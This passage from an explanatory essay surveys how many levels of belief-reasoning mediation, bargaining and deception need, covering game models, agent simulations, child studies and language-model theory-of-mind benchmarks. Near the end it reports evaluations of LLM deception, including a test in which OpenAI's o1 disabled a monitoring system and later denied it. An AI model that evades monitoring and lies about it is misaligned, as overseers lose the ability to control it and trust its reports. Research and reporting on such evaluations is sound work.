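A country's cost of fighting depends partly on what it wants, so predicting what its opponent will conclude about that cost takes second-order reasoning. But in these one-off conflicts, a mediator gains nothing by influencing that conclusion. She can help when a country's strength is hidden, and first-order reasoning is then enough, as long as both sides expect each other to follow her proposals.

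Fey and Ramsay also review evidence from real conflicts. In a study by the political scientist Burcu Savun, the predicted chance of success was 39.7% for mediators with a lot of independent information and 1.4% for those with none. But Savun measured information by the mediator's diplomatic, trade and alliance ties to the parties, which also give a mediator leverage. In a simulated border dispute with 212 students, mediators who only passed messages made agreement more likely than having no mediator. But they didn't leave the students better off, whereas mediators who could offer rewards and threaten punishments did.

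### When the bargaining goes on

Revealing a preference is riskier for Ann if she and Bob will keep haggling. If she offers to come down from 90 to 80, Bob may conclude that she would take 60, and wait for her to come down further. Bob has the same worry about raising his offer, so neither of them moves.

John Dunlop, a mediator and former US labour secretary, described a way to stop one side from concluding that the other would accept less. The mediator asks each side privately whether it would accept a compromise, and reveals the answers only if both say yes. She can then tell them that "even if they do not know it, they have an agreement". If only one side accepts, the other does not find out. Inventing this method requires second-order reasoning, because the inventor must consider what one side would believe about the other, but a mediator can use it without such reasoning.

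*Mediation*, by Jarque, Ponsatí and Sakovics, analyses a procedure of this kind. A buyer and a seller, each with a private limit, send offers to a mediator, who reveals nothing until the offers are compatible. They can't withdraw an offer, and delay costs them money. If few enough people are unable to concede at all, there is an equilibrium in which some pairs settle on a compromise. In a comparable model of face-to-face bargaining, if people respond only to the current offers and their current beliefs, each waits for the other to give in completely.

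*Mediation in reputational bargaining* (Fanning, 2019) gives an example of the gains from compromise. If buyers insist on a price of 1 and sellers on 4, a buyer who would pay 3 will never reach a deal with a seller who would take 2, but both would accept 2.50. More possible compromises aren't always better. When Jarque and colleagues calculated the results for evenly spread price limits, people did worst with no compromise price, but among the other equilibria, they did worse the more compromise prices they used. There may also be other, more elaborate equilibria in which people compromise without a mediator, so it isn't certain that they need a mediator.

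Fanning studied a different situation in which Dunlop's method fails. Two people are dividing a dollar, and each may be an inflexible type who never accepts less than a fixed share. Flexible people pretend to be inflexible for a while, hoping that the other will give in. Suppose Ann privately accepts Carol's compromise, and Carol announces nothing. Ann concludes that Bob must have refused and is probably inflexible, so she has more reason to give in. If Bob is flexible, he can predict this, so he does better to refuse the compromise and wait.

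Carol can repair the method by sometimes saying nothing even when both have accepted. Her silence is then less discouraging, because Bob may have accepted. Fanning proves that this can leave both sides better off than bargaining without a mediator if they are likely to be flexible. It works only if Carol can commit to it, because once both have accepted she will want to announce the deal.

To see the problem by reasoning alone, Carol has to think that Bob expects (one) Ann to believe (two) that he intends (three) never to give in. This third-order attribution seems to be the deepest that any of these models requires of the procedure's designer.

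### A mediator who can't refuse a good deal

Several of these methods require the mediator to let a deal fail when she knows it would benefit both sides. Hörner and colleagues argue that a mediator who can't commit to giving up may do no better than direct talks. *Mediators and Bilateral Trade* (Pauzner and Eilat, 2015) examines the same difficulty in a sale.

When limits for the bicycle are spread evenly from 0 to 150, the best unsubsidised rule refuses every sale in which the two limits are less than 37.50 apart. If Ann's limit is 90 and Bob's is 105, Carol has to refuse a sale that she knows would leave them 15 better off between them. If she is too kind to do that, Ann and Bob will expect her to relent, and will exaggerate. They are then reasoning about Carol's intentions, which also count as mental states. To understand why Ann exaggerates, Carol has to think that Ann believes (one)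 that Carol intends (two) to relent.

Carol can avoid this problem by learning less. She asks each of them only whether they would trade at 75. Ann says no and Bob says yes. Carol can now refuse the sale in good faith, because for all she knows Ann's limit is 140, and on average a sale between two people who gave these answers would gain nothing. Her question works as a posted price. Pauzner and Eilat prove that when limits are evenly spread, a kind mediator can't improve on a posted price with a single round of more detailed questions, or with several rounds if people behave in certain natural ways. She therefore gets 75% of the ideal gain instead of 84%, and understanding Ann and Bob better wouldn't help her, because she would have to act on what she knew.

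### Controlling what people learn about their own case

All these mediators deal with people who know what an agreement is worth to them. In a lawsuit, the parties may be unsure of this too, and an experienced mediator can help them find out. *Shuttle diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) shows that a mediator who controls how quickly the parties find out can bring about every worthwhile deal.

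In their example, a buyer and a seller each have a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, but neither knows their own value yet. The mediator fixes a price of 0.5. She then visits them repeatedly, helping each to check privately whether their value lies at the very top or bottom of the range that is still possible. If it doesn't, the range shrinks slightly at both ends and she continues. The first to discover their value decides whether the sale goes ahead.

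Suppose the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's is 0.6. The buyer's value is further from the middle, so he discovers it first and buys at a price of 0.5. The sale is worthwhile, but a seller who already knew her value would have refused that price. This seller accepts the procedure because, as far as she knows, her value is as likely to be below 0.5 as above it. The procedure therefore avoids the losses that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved unavoidable when people know their own values from the start.

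In this version of shuttle diplomacy, the mediator tells neither party anything about the other, and she doesn't need to know their values herself. She has to control what each party knows about their own stake, but she doesn't have to consider what either thinks about the other's mind. She therefore needs very little nested reasoning, even though shuttle diplomacy seems to need it more than other kinds of mediation because the mediator spends her time carrying information between two rooms.

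### Skilled mediators on the telephone

Mediation can make out-of-court settlement much more likely. Fanning cites a study that randomly assigned people in contested custody cases to mediation. Of those who received it, 89% settled out of court, compared with 28% of the control group.

Mediators also differ greatly in how often they close deals. Larsen, Lu and Zhang (2021), in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, analysed 78,950 negotiations over used cars at six American auction houses. When the bidding on a car didn't reach the seller's secret minimum, an employee acted as mediator, telephoning the seller and the highest bidder in turn and passing on offers until one of them accepted or quit. Among the 119 mediators in the data, one at the 25th percentile closed 40.6% of their negotiations, while one at the 75th percentile closed 75.4%.

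Part of this gap arose because the better mediators tended to get easier negotiations, such as those where the seller's minimum was lower. After the researchers controlled for the car, the date, the buyer, the seller and the auction results, the better mediator was still about 22% more likely to close a deal. Chance alone would have produced a gap of about 6%. The mediators had no detectable effect on the price, so the better ones weren't simply pushing one side to give way.

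The more successful mediators were better at getting an early agreement. Among the most successful third, 66.7% of negotiations ended in agreement in the first round, compared with 34.1% for the least successful third. When the first round didn't produce an agreement, the more successful mediators were less likely to keep the two sides talking. Larsen and colleagues calculate that if the least successful third had matched the most successful third in the first round alone, their overall success rate would have risen from 46.5% to 72.9%.

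The study didn't measure what the mediators thought. A good mediator may realise that the seller is holding out because he thinks the bidder would pay more, and talk him out of it. This second-order reasoning would produce early agreements. But so would a good guess about the lowest price the seller would take, which needs only first-order reasoning, or a reputation for not wasting people's time, which needs no reasoning about beliefs.

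## Do negotiators reach better agreements when they reason at higher orders?

It is hard to say whether the better used-car mediators reasoned more deeply, because nobody knows what they were thinking. Simulated negotiators avoid this problem because a programmer decides how many levels of reasoning each one can use. *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) reports an experiment in which computer agents bargained in pairs, without a mediator.

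### Trading chips

The agents played a game called Colored Trails. Two players start at the centre of a board of 25 tiles in five colours. Each has four coloured chips and must hand in a chip of the matching colour to step onto a tile. Each also has a private goal, a tile at least three steps away. A player earns 100 points for every step towards the goal, another 500 for reaching it, and 50 for every chip left over. The players take turns to propose a new division of all eight chips. Whoever receives a proposal can accept it, make a counteroffer, or quit, in which case both keep the chips they had. Each player loses one point per round.

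Like Ann and Bob, the players in Colored Trails can both gain from a deal, but they disagree about how to divide the gains and neither knows what the other wants. But Ann and Bob's gains add up to 40 whatever the price. In the game, a chip worth 50 points to one player may get the other to the goal, so the deal they choose also affects the total gain.

### What each order adds

A zero-order agent attributes no wants or beliefs to its partner and only keeps track of which offers succeed. If partners have accepted 220 of its 250 offers to give two chips for one, it estimates that the next such offer has an 88% chance. For an offer $O$ with an estimated chance $b(O)$, its expected score is

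$$EV_0(O) = b(O)\,\pi(O) + (1-b(O))\,\pi(D_0),$$

where $\pi(O)$ is its score if the partner accepts and $\pi(D_0)$ is its score with the chips it already has. Suppose an agent is one white chip short of its goal and has two grey chips to spare, which gives it 300 points. Getting two white chips for one grey would raise its score to 900, and getting one white for both greys would raise it to 800. The gains are 600 and 500, so the agent makes the greedier offer only if it thinks that offer is at least five-sixths as likely to succeed as the other.

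The agent also learns during a game. When its partner proposes a deal, the agent lowers its estimate for any alternative that would leave the partner with fewer chips of some colour. It multiplies that estimate by $(1-\lambda)^m$, where $m$ is the number of such colours and $\lambda$ is the agent's learning speed. An agent with a learning speed of 0 never adjusts its estimates, so it repeats the same offer until the partner proposes something it likes.

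A first-order agent puts itself in its partner's place and asks what the partner wants. Suppose the partner offers a grey chip for a black one. If the partner's goal were in the bottom right corner, this trade would gain it 600 points. If its goal were in the bottom left corner, the trade would gain it only 50, and it could have gained 150 by offering a white chip instead. The agent concludes that the bottom right corner is much more likely. It then predicts how a zero-order partner with each possible goal would respond to its own offers, and calculates

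$$EV_1(O) = (1-c)\,EV_0(O) + c\sum_{l} p(l)\,EV_1(O \mid l).$$

Here $p(l)$ is the estimated probability that the partner's goal is tile $l$, and $EV_1(O \mid l)$ is the score the agent predicts in that case. The number $c$ is the agent's confidence in this way of reasoning. When the agent predicts the partner's behaviour poorly, $c$ falls and it relies more on its record of past offers.

A second-order agent also considers what its partner will think (one) the agent wants (two). In one example, one offer would let the partner rule out five tiles as the agent's goal, while another would let it rule out only two. The agent can choose the first if it wants the partner to make a useful counteroffer, or the second if it wants to reveal less about its goal. It can also mislead the partner about its goal, for instance by exaggerating the value of chips it already has.

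Revealing a goal through offers therefore takes the same two levels of belief reasoning as disguising it, or as Ann's lie about her limit. If the agents could talk, an honest one could name its goal without having to work out what its partner would infer.

### Who gets the larger share

Each pair of agents played 200 practice games and then 1,000 that counted, each on a new board, and the researchers repeated this ten times. Two zero-order agents achieved the highest joint score. When both had a learning speed of about 0.2, they gained over 400 points in an average of 4.4 turns. Good agreements in this game therefore don't require either side to think about what the other wants.

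But each zero-order agent can take more for itself by learning more slowly, because its partner then does most of the adjusting. If neither adjusts, they usually fail to agree and are only penalized for the wasted rounds. De Weerd and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma and conclude that natural selection would eventually make negotiations between zero-order agents break down completely. Their results don't quite support that, because they didn't simulate natural selection, and in the simulations they did run, an agent whose partner never budged did better by adjusting than by also refusing. Selection should make these agents very stubborn, and some deals would fail, but if nobody conceded, the first agent to do so would benefit.

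A first-order agent can work out that a poor deal is better than none, so it gives way to a stubborn zero-order partner. Both then gain, but the zero-order partner takes the larger share, and their joint score is no higher than that of two zero-order agents. The first-order agent also assumes that its partner learns at the same speed as it does, so if it learns slowly and has to move first, it expects the negotiation to fail and quits without making an offer. Two first-order agents have the highest joint score when both learn as fast as possible. Again, each can gain by learning more slowly, though only down to a speed of about 0.2, and this lowers their joint score.

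Second-order reasoning has no advantage over first-order reasoning against a zero-order partner. Against a first-order partner, a second-order agent usually gets the larger share, regardless of who makes the first offer and even when it is wrong about how fast the partner learns. Two second-order agents divide the gains almost evenly. The learning speed that is best for each of them is also best for the pair, so selfishness no longer keeps them from their best joint result. That result is still lower than the best joint result for two zero-order agents, partly because second-order agents use turns to make offers they expect the partner to refuse, hoping for a better counteroffer.

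The extra levels of reasoning made good agreements more stable but didn't make the best ones better. The gain in stability may come partly from looking further ahead, not just from reasoning about minds. A zero-order agent considers only whether its partner will accept, while a first-order agent also predicts the counteroffer, which is one step further ahead. The researchers didn't test an agent that could look ahead without attributing goals or beliefs, which would have separated the two effects.

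### Students against the agents

De Weerd and colleagues also had 27 students play 24 games each, eight against each order of agent. The students knew that they were playing a computer, but not that its reasoning would change. A third-order agent then estimated from their offers which order each student's play most resembled.

The students' offers resembled first- and second-order reasoning more than zero-order reasoning throughout. They resembled second-order reasoning significantly more when the partner also used it, and the students adjusted in this way within eight games. Adults in other experiments have usually adapted more slowly.

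However, an offer can resemble second-order reasoning without resulting from it. Second-order agents tend to open with offers that favour themselves, so a student who simply responded to a hard bargainer by bargaining hard might also be classified as second-order. The students' scores also suggest that they didn't always reason at the second order. They scored 60 points more than the zero-order agents but 50 points less than the first-order agents, which simulated second-order agents usually beat.

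When the students negotiated with second-order agents, both sides scored about the same. These games also tended to end closer to a Pareto-optimal deal, where neither side could do better without the other doing worse. Pareto optimality is a stricter test than reaching agreement. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), for example, language-model negotiators reached agreement 96.2% of the time, but only 0.7% of their agreements were Pareto optimal.

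### Adding a rival and changing the board

In another version of the game, two agents compete to trade with a third, the responder, and all three can see one another's goals. The two rivals each make one offer at the same time, and the responder accepts whichever is better for her, or neither. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, by De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, gives an example of what second-order reasoning adds here. A second-order agent realises that its rival will consider the responder's wishes, and expects the rival's offer to move her five tiles closer to her goal. If the agent matches this offer, it gains 40 points if she accepts, but she will choose between the two offers at random, so its expected gain is only 20 points. If it gives her enough chips to reach her goal, it gains 30 points for certain, so it makes this more generous offer.

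*Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) reports a larger, later simulation of such a game by the same researchers. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same from game to game, two zero-order rivals gained about 15 points each on average, and the responder gained 21.4. Two second-order rivals gained 14.4 each, and the responder gained 28.1. The total rose from about 51 to 57, but the responder, who wasn't reasoning about anyone's mind, got the whole increase. Third-order reasoning helped only the agent that used it, and fourth-order reasoning made no significant difference.

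The results were very different when every game had a new board, new chips and new goals. A first-order agent gained 22.0 points against a zero-order rival, which gained nothing. De Weerd and colleagues conclude that theory of mind is most valuable in unpredictable surroundings, because an agent that knows what others want can predict their choices in situations it has never seen.

But the zero-order agent's failure depends heavily on how the researchers programmed it. In the 2015 experiment, zero-order agents also faced a new board every time, but they grouped offers by the number of chips changing hands, so experience on one board helped them on the next. The 2022 agents kept a separate record for every possible situation. With $5^{25}$ possible boards, they almost never had relevant experience and kept asking for all the chips. Understanding what people want is one way to apply old lessons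 to a new negotiation, but a rule of thumb such as "give two, get one" may also work.

### Competition rewards depth more than coordination does

Colored Trails mixes conflict with common interest. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind: Did Evolution Fool Us?*, studied the two separately. They simulated agents of orders zero to four, each of which assumed that its opponent reasoned less deeply than itself and tried to learn how deeply. Every pairing played two games for 512 rounds. One was hide-and-seek, where the seeker wins if both choose the same place and the hider wins otherwise. The other was "battle of the sexes", where both players want to choose the same place but prefer different places.

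In hide-and-seek, the agent that reasoned at a higher order won on average. Its advantage was smaller when the difference in order was larger, because an agent that considers more possibilities about its opponent has more to learn. Devaine and colleagues then let the more successful orders spread through a population. Zero-order agents died out first, then first-order agents, and so on until only fourth-order agents remained. Four was the highest order available, so the result shows that higher orders were favored but not at what order the benefit would stop.

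In the coordination game, two zero-order agents failed to coordinate, and so did two first-order agents. Agents of different orders did much better. First-order agents with a higher-order partner got the best results, perhaps because the partner who understands more can adapt, as happened when zero-order agents got the larger share in Colored Trails. Two second-order agents also coordinated well. Each wrongly assumed that the other reasoned at a lower order, but one typically decided that its partner was zero-order and the other that its partner was first-order, so they behaved like agents of different orders. The population settled at about one-third first-order and two-thirds second-order agents.

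*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports a similar failure in an experiment with two first-order language-model agents. When they failed to coordinate, each assumed that the other would now change its choice, and they often failed again.

If hide-and-seek represents deceiving a wary person and battle of the sexes represents finding a deal, these results count against the hypothesis that mediation needs more levels than deception. Extra levels kept helping players in hide-and-seek, but going beyond the second gave them no advantage in battle of the sexes. The three-player version of Colored Trails fits this pattern, since third-order reasoning won trades for the reasoner without increasing the total gains.

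The comparison is loose, though. Players in hide-and-seek try to predict each other, but neither has a private fact to lie about. Battle of the sexes involves no secret limits, which are the main reason Ann and Bob might need Carol. The simulations also don't measure how many levels a task *requires*. As in matching pennies, a hider who tosses a coin breaks even against any seeker, and one level is enough to beat a zero-order seeker. The fourth level gives an advantage over opponents with three, so its value depends on who else is playing.

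Whether a particular order of reasoning survives also depends on the modeller's choices. Devaine and colleagues found that adding simple agents that learn only from rewards made little difference, except in games of eight rounds or fewer, where some of these agents survived. In *Evolution of a theory of mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) modelled a game in which players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. Agents with limited reasoning flourished, but only if, among other conditions, they sometimes made reasoning mistakes.

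There is some evidence that people do better in competitive games when they think about an opponent's mind. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau had people play hide-and-seek against computer agents, some of which could reason about beliefs. Participants beat these belief-reasoning agents when they thought they were playing each other, but lost when the researchers presented the same game as casino gambling. The rules and opponents were the same, so the difference came from what participants believed about the game.

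### Children who have to choose the same box

Children may find second-order reasoning easier when they are trying to cooperate. In *I Know You Don't Know I Know*, Grueneisen, Wyman and Tomasello tested 52 pairs of six-year-olds with four boxes of gummy bears. Pictures showed that three boxes held two each and the fourth held four. Each child put a ball into a box without seeing the other's choice, and the pair got the sweets only if both chose the same box.

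While the second child was out of the room, the experimenter told the first that he had mixed up the pictures and that the four gummy bears were really in another box. The first child should still choose the box with the picture of four, because the partner will expect to find them there. This takes first-order reasoning. The second child had secretly watched everything on a monitor except the first child's choice, so she knew where the four gummy bears were and knew that her partner knew. She should also choose the box with the picture of four, but this takes second-order reasoning, because she has to recognize that her partner thinks she believes the picture is correct.

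Among the first children, 55.7% chose the box with the wrong picture, compared with 7.7% in a control condition where each child could get the sweets alone. Among the second children, the figures were 46.2% and 19.2%. Children in the control condition had the same information, so the difference probably wasn't due to children forgetting or misunderstanding where the sweets were.

However, an adult gave the second children most of the reasoning the task was meant to test. The adult pointed out that their partner didn't know they had been watching and would probably choose the box he thought they would choose. Of the 11 who chose the correct box and gave a reason, only five mentioned their partner.

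Grueneisen and colleagues contrast their results with studies of competitive games. In one, a child had to empty whichever of two cups an opponent was going to pick, and hardly any children under ten used second-order reasoning. In another, nine- and ten-year-olds playing against a computer reliably passed the first-order task but not the second-order one. If cooperation brings out second-order reasoning years earlier, children might use it to reach agreements before they can use it to outwit a suspicious opponent, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts.

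But these studies differ in more than cooperation. The cup game relied on children's explanations of their choices, because a child who doesn't think about the opponent at all may empty the same cup as one who reasons at the second order. The computer game had no real partner, and in the gummy-bear game the adult gave hints. A fairer test would use the same boxes and hints, but reward the second child for choosing a different box from the first child's.

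## How many levels of belief can people and language models track?

In the gummy-bear game, a child could pick the right box without much second-order reasoning, because an adult had already done most of it aloud. Written tests of theory of mind have a similar weakness. Researchers usually grade a question by how many times "thinks" appears in it, but a question that uses it four times can still be easy to answer.

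Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol together put a key in a drawer. The question "Where does Ann think Bob thinks Carol thinks the key is?" is worded as a third-order question. But all three saw the key go into the drawer and saw one another watching, so anyone who remembers where it went will answer correctly.

Now suppose Carol goes home, and Ann and Bob move the key to a shelf. Then Bob leaves too, and Ann puts the key in her pocket. The answer is still the drawer, but now each name in the question makes a difference:

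| Whose belief | Where the key is | Event that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's | Pocket | Ann moves it alone |
| Bob's, according to Ann | Shelf | Ann and Bob move it together |
| Carol's, according to Bob, according to Ann | Drawer | All three put it away |

The psychologists You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, use this difference to define effective order. They cut the chain of names short after the first name, then after the second, and so on. For each shortened chain, they find the latest event in the story that settles the belief. If $s_j$ is that event for the first $j$ names, a question with $k$ names has the effective order

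$$r = |\{s_1, \ldots, s_k\}| \leq k,$$

which is the number of different events. In the short version of the key story, one event settles everything, so $r = 1$. In the longer version $r = 3$, and the question has full effective order.

Even then, a correct answer doesn't prove that someone reasoned through every level. Carol thinks the key is in the drawer, so a reader who ignores Ann and Bob still gets it right. We could block that shortcut by having Carol watch through the window as the key goes onto the shelf, and later tell Bob, but not Ann, what she saw. Carol now thinks the key is on the shelf, and Bob knows she does, but Ann still thinks that Bob thinks that Carol thinks it is in the drawer. But a reader could still answer correctly by looking for the last place where all three openly saw the key together. Effective order describes a story and a question, and as You and colleagues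 acknowledge, it doesn't establish the least reasoning that could produce the answer.

### Older tests, recounted

You and colleagues calculated the effective order of the hardest questions in three existing tests for language models:

| Test | Order by wording | Questions | Average effective order | Questions with full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
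| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions had an effective order of four, and 89 had an effective order of one or two. In 85% of them, the right answer was also the object's real location or the answer to a question with a shorter chain of names.

About half of the missing levels in Hi-ToM were missing because someone in the chain had seen the same event as the people named before them. Another third were missing because, although people had seen different things, nothing that one of them missed had affected the object. In the remaining cases, the story stated outright what one character thought about another's belief.

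### Did people really manage five levels?

Psychologists had long believed that most adults could track four or five levels of belief. Wilson and colleagues showed that people can answer the usual test questions correctly by following only part of the chain of beliefs. One question, supposedly at level nine, concerned three housemates and a shopping list. Participants had to judge whether a long statement about the housemates' thoughts was true. The correct answer was "false", but 14 of the 16 ways to shorten the chain from one end or the other also gave "false".

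They wrote new stories in which most shortcuts lead to a wrong answer. In one, a boy, Peter, leaves his drawing in a box. His family then move it around the house and garden, and not all of them know what the others have seen. Participants had to say where Peter thinks that Mary thinks that Mum thinks that Dad thinks that Gran thinks it is. The answer is the box. Gran thinks the drawing is in the study, and Dad thinks that she thinks it is in the kitchen, so someone who tracks only one or two levels of belief picks the wrong room.

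Guessing among the seven possible answers would succeed 14% of the time. People answered 80% of the fifth-order questions correctly on two of the old stories and 17% on the new ones, although they could reread the text as often as they liked. In a second experiment, another group scored 15% on the new stories. A similar group scored 45% after the researchers offered a £10 bonus, suggested using pen and paper, and asked easier questions about the same story first. Even with this help, the first- and second-order questions were the only ones that most people answered correctly on both stories.

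The researchers changed the money and the help together, so it isn't clear which mattered. The new stories also have more characters and places to remember, which may make even their easier questions harder than the usual tests. Still, people who seemed to manage five levels comfortably mostly couldn't track that many when the shortcuts stopped working.

### Models that matched adults

Language models went through a similar reassessment. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) first published the results of *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* in 2024, using models that are now old. They wrote seven short stories about everyday events, such as a surprise or a rivalry at work, and true-or-false statements about what the characters thought. More than 29,000 people in Britain each judged one statement, and the researchers compared the majority answer for each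 statement with the models' answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them on the hardest statements, which the researchers called sixth-order. That count includes the reader's own mental state, so these were at most fifth-order attributions.

You and your colleagues also estimated the effective order of these statements. The averages, from the easiest of the five levels to the hardest, were 1.00, 1.07, 1.50, 1.50 and 2.00, and no statement had an effective order above three. The stories had no log of events, so a language model identified which event settled each belief. This makes the figures less certain than those for the other tests.

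GPT-4's success on the hardest statements is therefore evidence that it could track about two levels of belief, not five. The comparison with adults is still valid because people and models judged the same statements, but both could use the same shortcuts.

### A test that forces every level

For their own test, HopToM, You and colleagues decided who would know what before writing the stories. They created 100 situations and wrote each as a narrative and as a dialogue. Every version has one question at each order from one to five, all with full effective order. There are no answers to choose from. In September 2026, they tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in several ways:

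| Correct answers (%) | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Sol** | | | | | |
| Answering directly | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Reasoning step by step | 94 | 58 | 52 | 42 | 44 |
| With an external record | 89 | 70 | 67 | 76 | 90 |
| **Average of all four models** | | | | | |
| Answering directly | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Reasoning step by step | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
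| With an external record | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 |

(The figures for direct answers include the dialogues, while the others cover only the narratives, so small differences between them mean little.)

The scores fall sharply after the first order and again after the third, but hardly change in between. Two models did slightly better at the fifth order than at the fourth. You and colleagues suggest this is a side effect of how they built the stories. The event that determines the answer about a deeper chain of beliefs always comes earlier in the story, so a model that simply names an early location will sometimes get the deepest question right.

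Prompting the models to reason step by step raised their average score at every order of belief. GPT-6 Sol, which was the best at answering directly, improved clearly only at the fourth and fifth orders.

The external record helped much more with the deep questions. In this method, called HopTrace, the model reads the story once and writes down each event that affects a belief, including who witnessed it and who knew they had witnessed it. An ordinary program then searches these records for the latest event that settles each chain of beliefs. Because the program does this, the model never has to nest one belief inside another to answer a question.

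The remaining mistakes seem to come from errors in the records. On a set of 90 questions, the program scored 73.1% with records that models had written and 100% with correct ones. The hard part for the models was working out who had seen what and who knew about it.

Earlier models had similar trouble at the first order. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 could predict that she would be misled, but often made the same prediction when the bag was transparent. Later researchers fixed many of these errors by spelling out that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag.

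The answer format also affected the scores. When You and colleagues offered seven possible answers to the questions about the narratives, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 35.2% to 89.2%, while GPT-6 Sol's stayed at about 55%. Options can help a model rule out wrong answers, but they didn't raise GPT-6 Sol's score, so Claude's low scores without them may understate how much it can track.

### One level too shallow

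You et al. examined the mistakes of two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, more closely. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3's would have been correct for a shorter chain of names. On second-order questions, most wrong answers stated what the last person named actually believed. Five- and six-year-olds mostly made the same mistake in the story about Murat's chocolate.

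The researchers also hid the story's paragraphs from the models one at a time to see which affected the answer. When a model had given the answer for a shorter chain, hiding the paragraph that determined that answer usually had the largest effect.

Some of HopToM's own questions still have shortcuts, since full effective order doesn't prevent two chains from having the same answer. On questions of the second order or higher, Gemma scored 64% and Qwen3 scored 56% when a shortcut worked, but both scored about 10% when every shortcut led to a wrong answer. If the four larger models show the same gap, even their modest scores overstate how well they track beliefs.

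You et al. tried three of the stories on 20 people from a Chinese online panel. They correctly answered 58.3% of the first-order questions, 31.7% of the second-order, 58.3% of the third-order, 6.7% of the fourth-order and 11.7% of the fifth-order. At the fourth order, they scored 41.7% on control questions about the same stories. Most of these control questions had a lower effective order than their wording suggests. This suggests that people find forced levels hard too.

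But these people had to answer from memory, while the models had the story in front of them, so the figures don't show that models track beliefs better than people. The adults got only 58.3% of the first-order questions right, although four-year-olds can pass a simple first-order test. Many of the adults' errors must have come from difficulty remembering a complicated story.

### Deceiving someone who has been warned

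The best-known tests of different orders of deception are in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (July 2023). They include the burglar task described earlier and a similar one in which the deceiver puts a label on one of two boxes. In the first-order versions, where the burglar suspects nothing, GPT-4 named the wrong room 98.33% of the time and labelled the wrong box every time.

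In the second-order versions, a friend warns you that the burglar knows about your plan. GPT-4 made the right choice 11.67% of the time with the rooms and 62.08% with the boxes. There were only two options, so 11.67% is much worse than guessing. GPT-4 probably kept choosing the lie that would have worked on an unsuspecting burglar. When prompted to think step by step about everyone's beliefs and intentions, it improved to 70% with the rooms and 72.92% with the boxes.

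In a related task, GPT-4 only had to predict where someone would look after receiving such a warning, and it was right 95.42% of the time when the task used rooms. So it could usually predict how a warned person would react, but without a prompt to reason, it failed to use this ability when choosing what to tell him.

The task is labelled second-order, but its effective order is one. The friend says outright that the burglar knows (one) what you plan (two), so a single sentence settles both levels. (The definition from You and colleagues covers beliefs about facts, such as where a key is, so applying it to a plan stretches it slightly.) GPT-4's failures are therefore poor evidence that it couldn't nest beliefs. They may only show that it had trouble giving up the usual way to mislead a burglar. A stricter version would leave out the friend's warning and have you notice the burglar reading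 your message describing the plan.

### Newer tests of deception

In *TactfulToM*, Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on conversations that contain white lies. Their first-order questions are about whether a statement is true and why the speaker made it. Their second-order questions are about which characters could have told the lie and which could have detected it. People scored over 85% on every kind of question. The models followed the characters' beliefs fairly well but were poor at identifying who could detect the lie. DeepSeek-V3, for example, got 18.5% to 39% of these questions right, depending on how clearly the conversation revealed the truth.

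These labels don't correspond to effective order either. To work out who could detect a lie, a reader can list everyone who has heard the truth, which requires several first-order attributions but no nesting. Liu and colleagues read DeepSeek's reasoning and found that it mostly used this method. Models also did much better with falsehoods that everyone recognises, such as the claim that Santa is real, because they could spot the lie without considering anyone's beliefs.

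Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, proposed reading tasks of increasing difficulty as a safety test. In the hardest, a character hides an inconvenient truth, and the model has to take the perspective of the person being deceived. Several models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI did worse as the tasks got harder, and Aoshima and Akiyama concluded that none was yet capable of scheming.

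That conclusion goes too far, because deceiving someone can be easier than understanding a story about deception. The same paper describes tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which OpenAI's o1 disabled a monitoring system and later denied knowing about it. If the person asking trusts the model, such a denial needs no more levels of belief than Ann's lie about the bicycle frame.

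Competitive games avoid some of the problems with stories, because researchers can set how deeply an opponent reasons. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents that reasoned at three different depths. For the models, the researchers replaced the names of the moves with letters, because language models are biased when they play the ordinary version. GPT-5 earned more than people did at every depth. It did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. In another game, GPT-4.1 earned far less than people when it only had to choose a move, but about the same when it had to predict the opponent's move first.

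Their labels need converting too. They call a player first-order if it estimates how often the opponent makes each move, and second-order if it anticipates that the opponent is tracking the player's moves. But counting moves attributes no mental state to anyone, and "my opponent expects me to choose rock" is a first-order attribution. The most sophisticated opponent, which they call second-order, therefore makes only first-order attributions, and outreasoning it would take second-order attribution.

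GPT-5 may also have won with fewer levels of reasoning. Each opponent played 40 rounds, and Wilson and colleagues point out that repeated play lets people use the results of shallow reasoning in one round as the starting point for the next. For example, in a game where the winner is whoever picks the number closest to two-thirds of the average, most people start at 20 to 35, which takes about two steps of reasoning. Over many rounds, they move towards zero, which would take at least 12 steps to work out in advance. Sohail and colleagues found no reliable link between how often players matched their reasoning to the opponent's depth and how much they earned.

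### Which orders are cheap?

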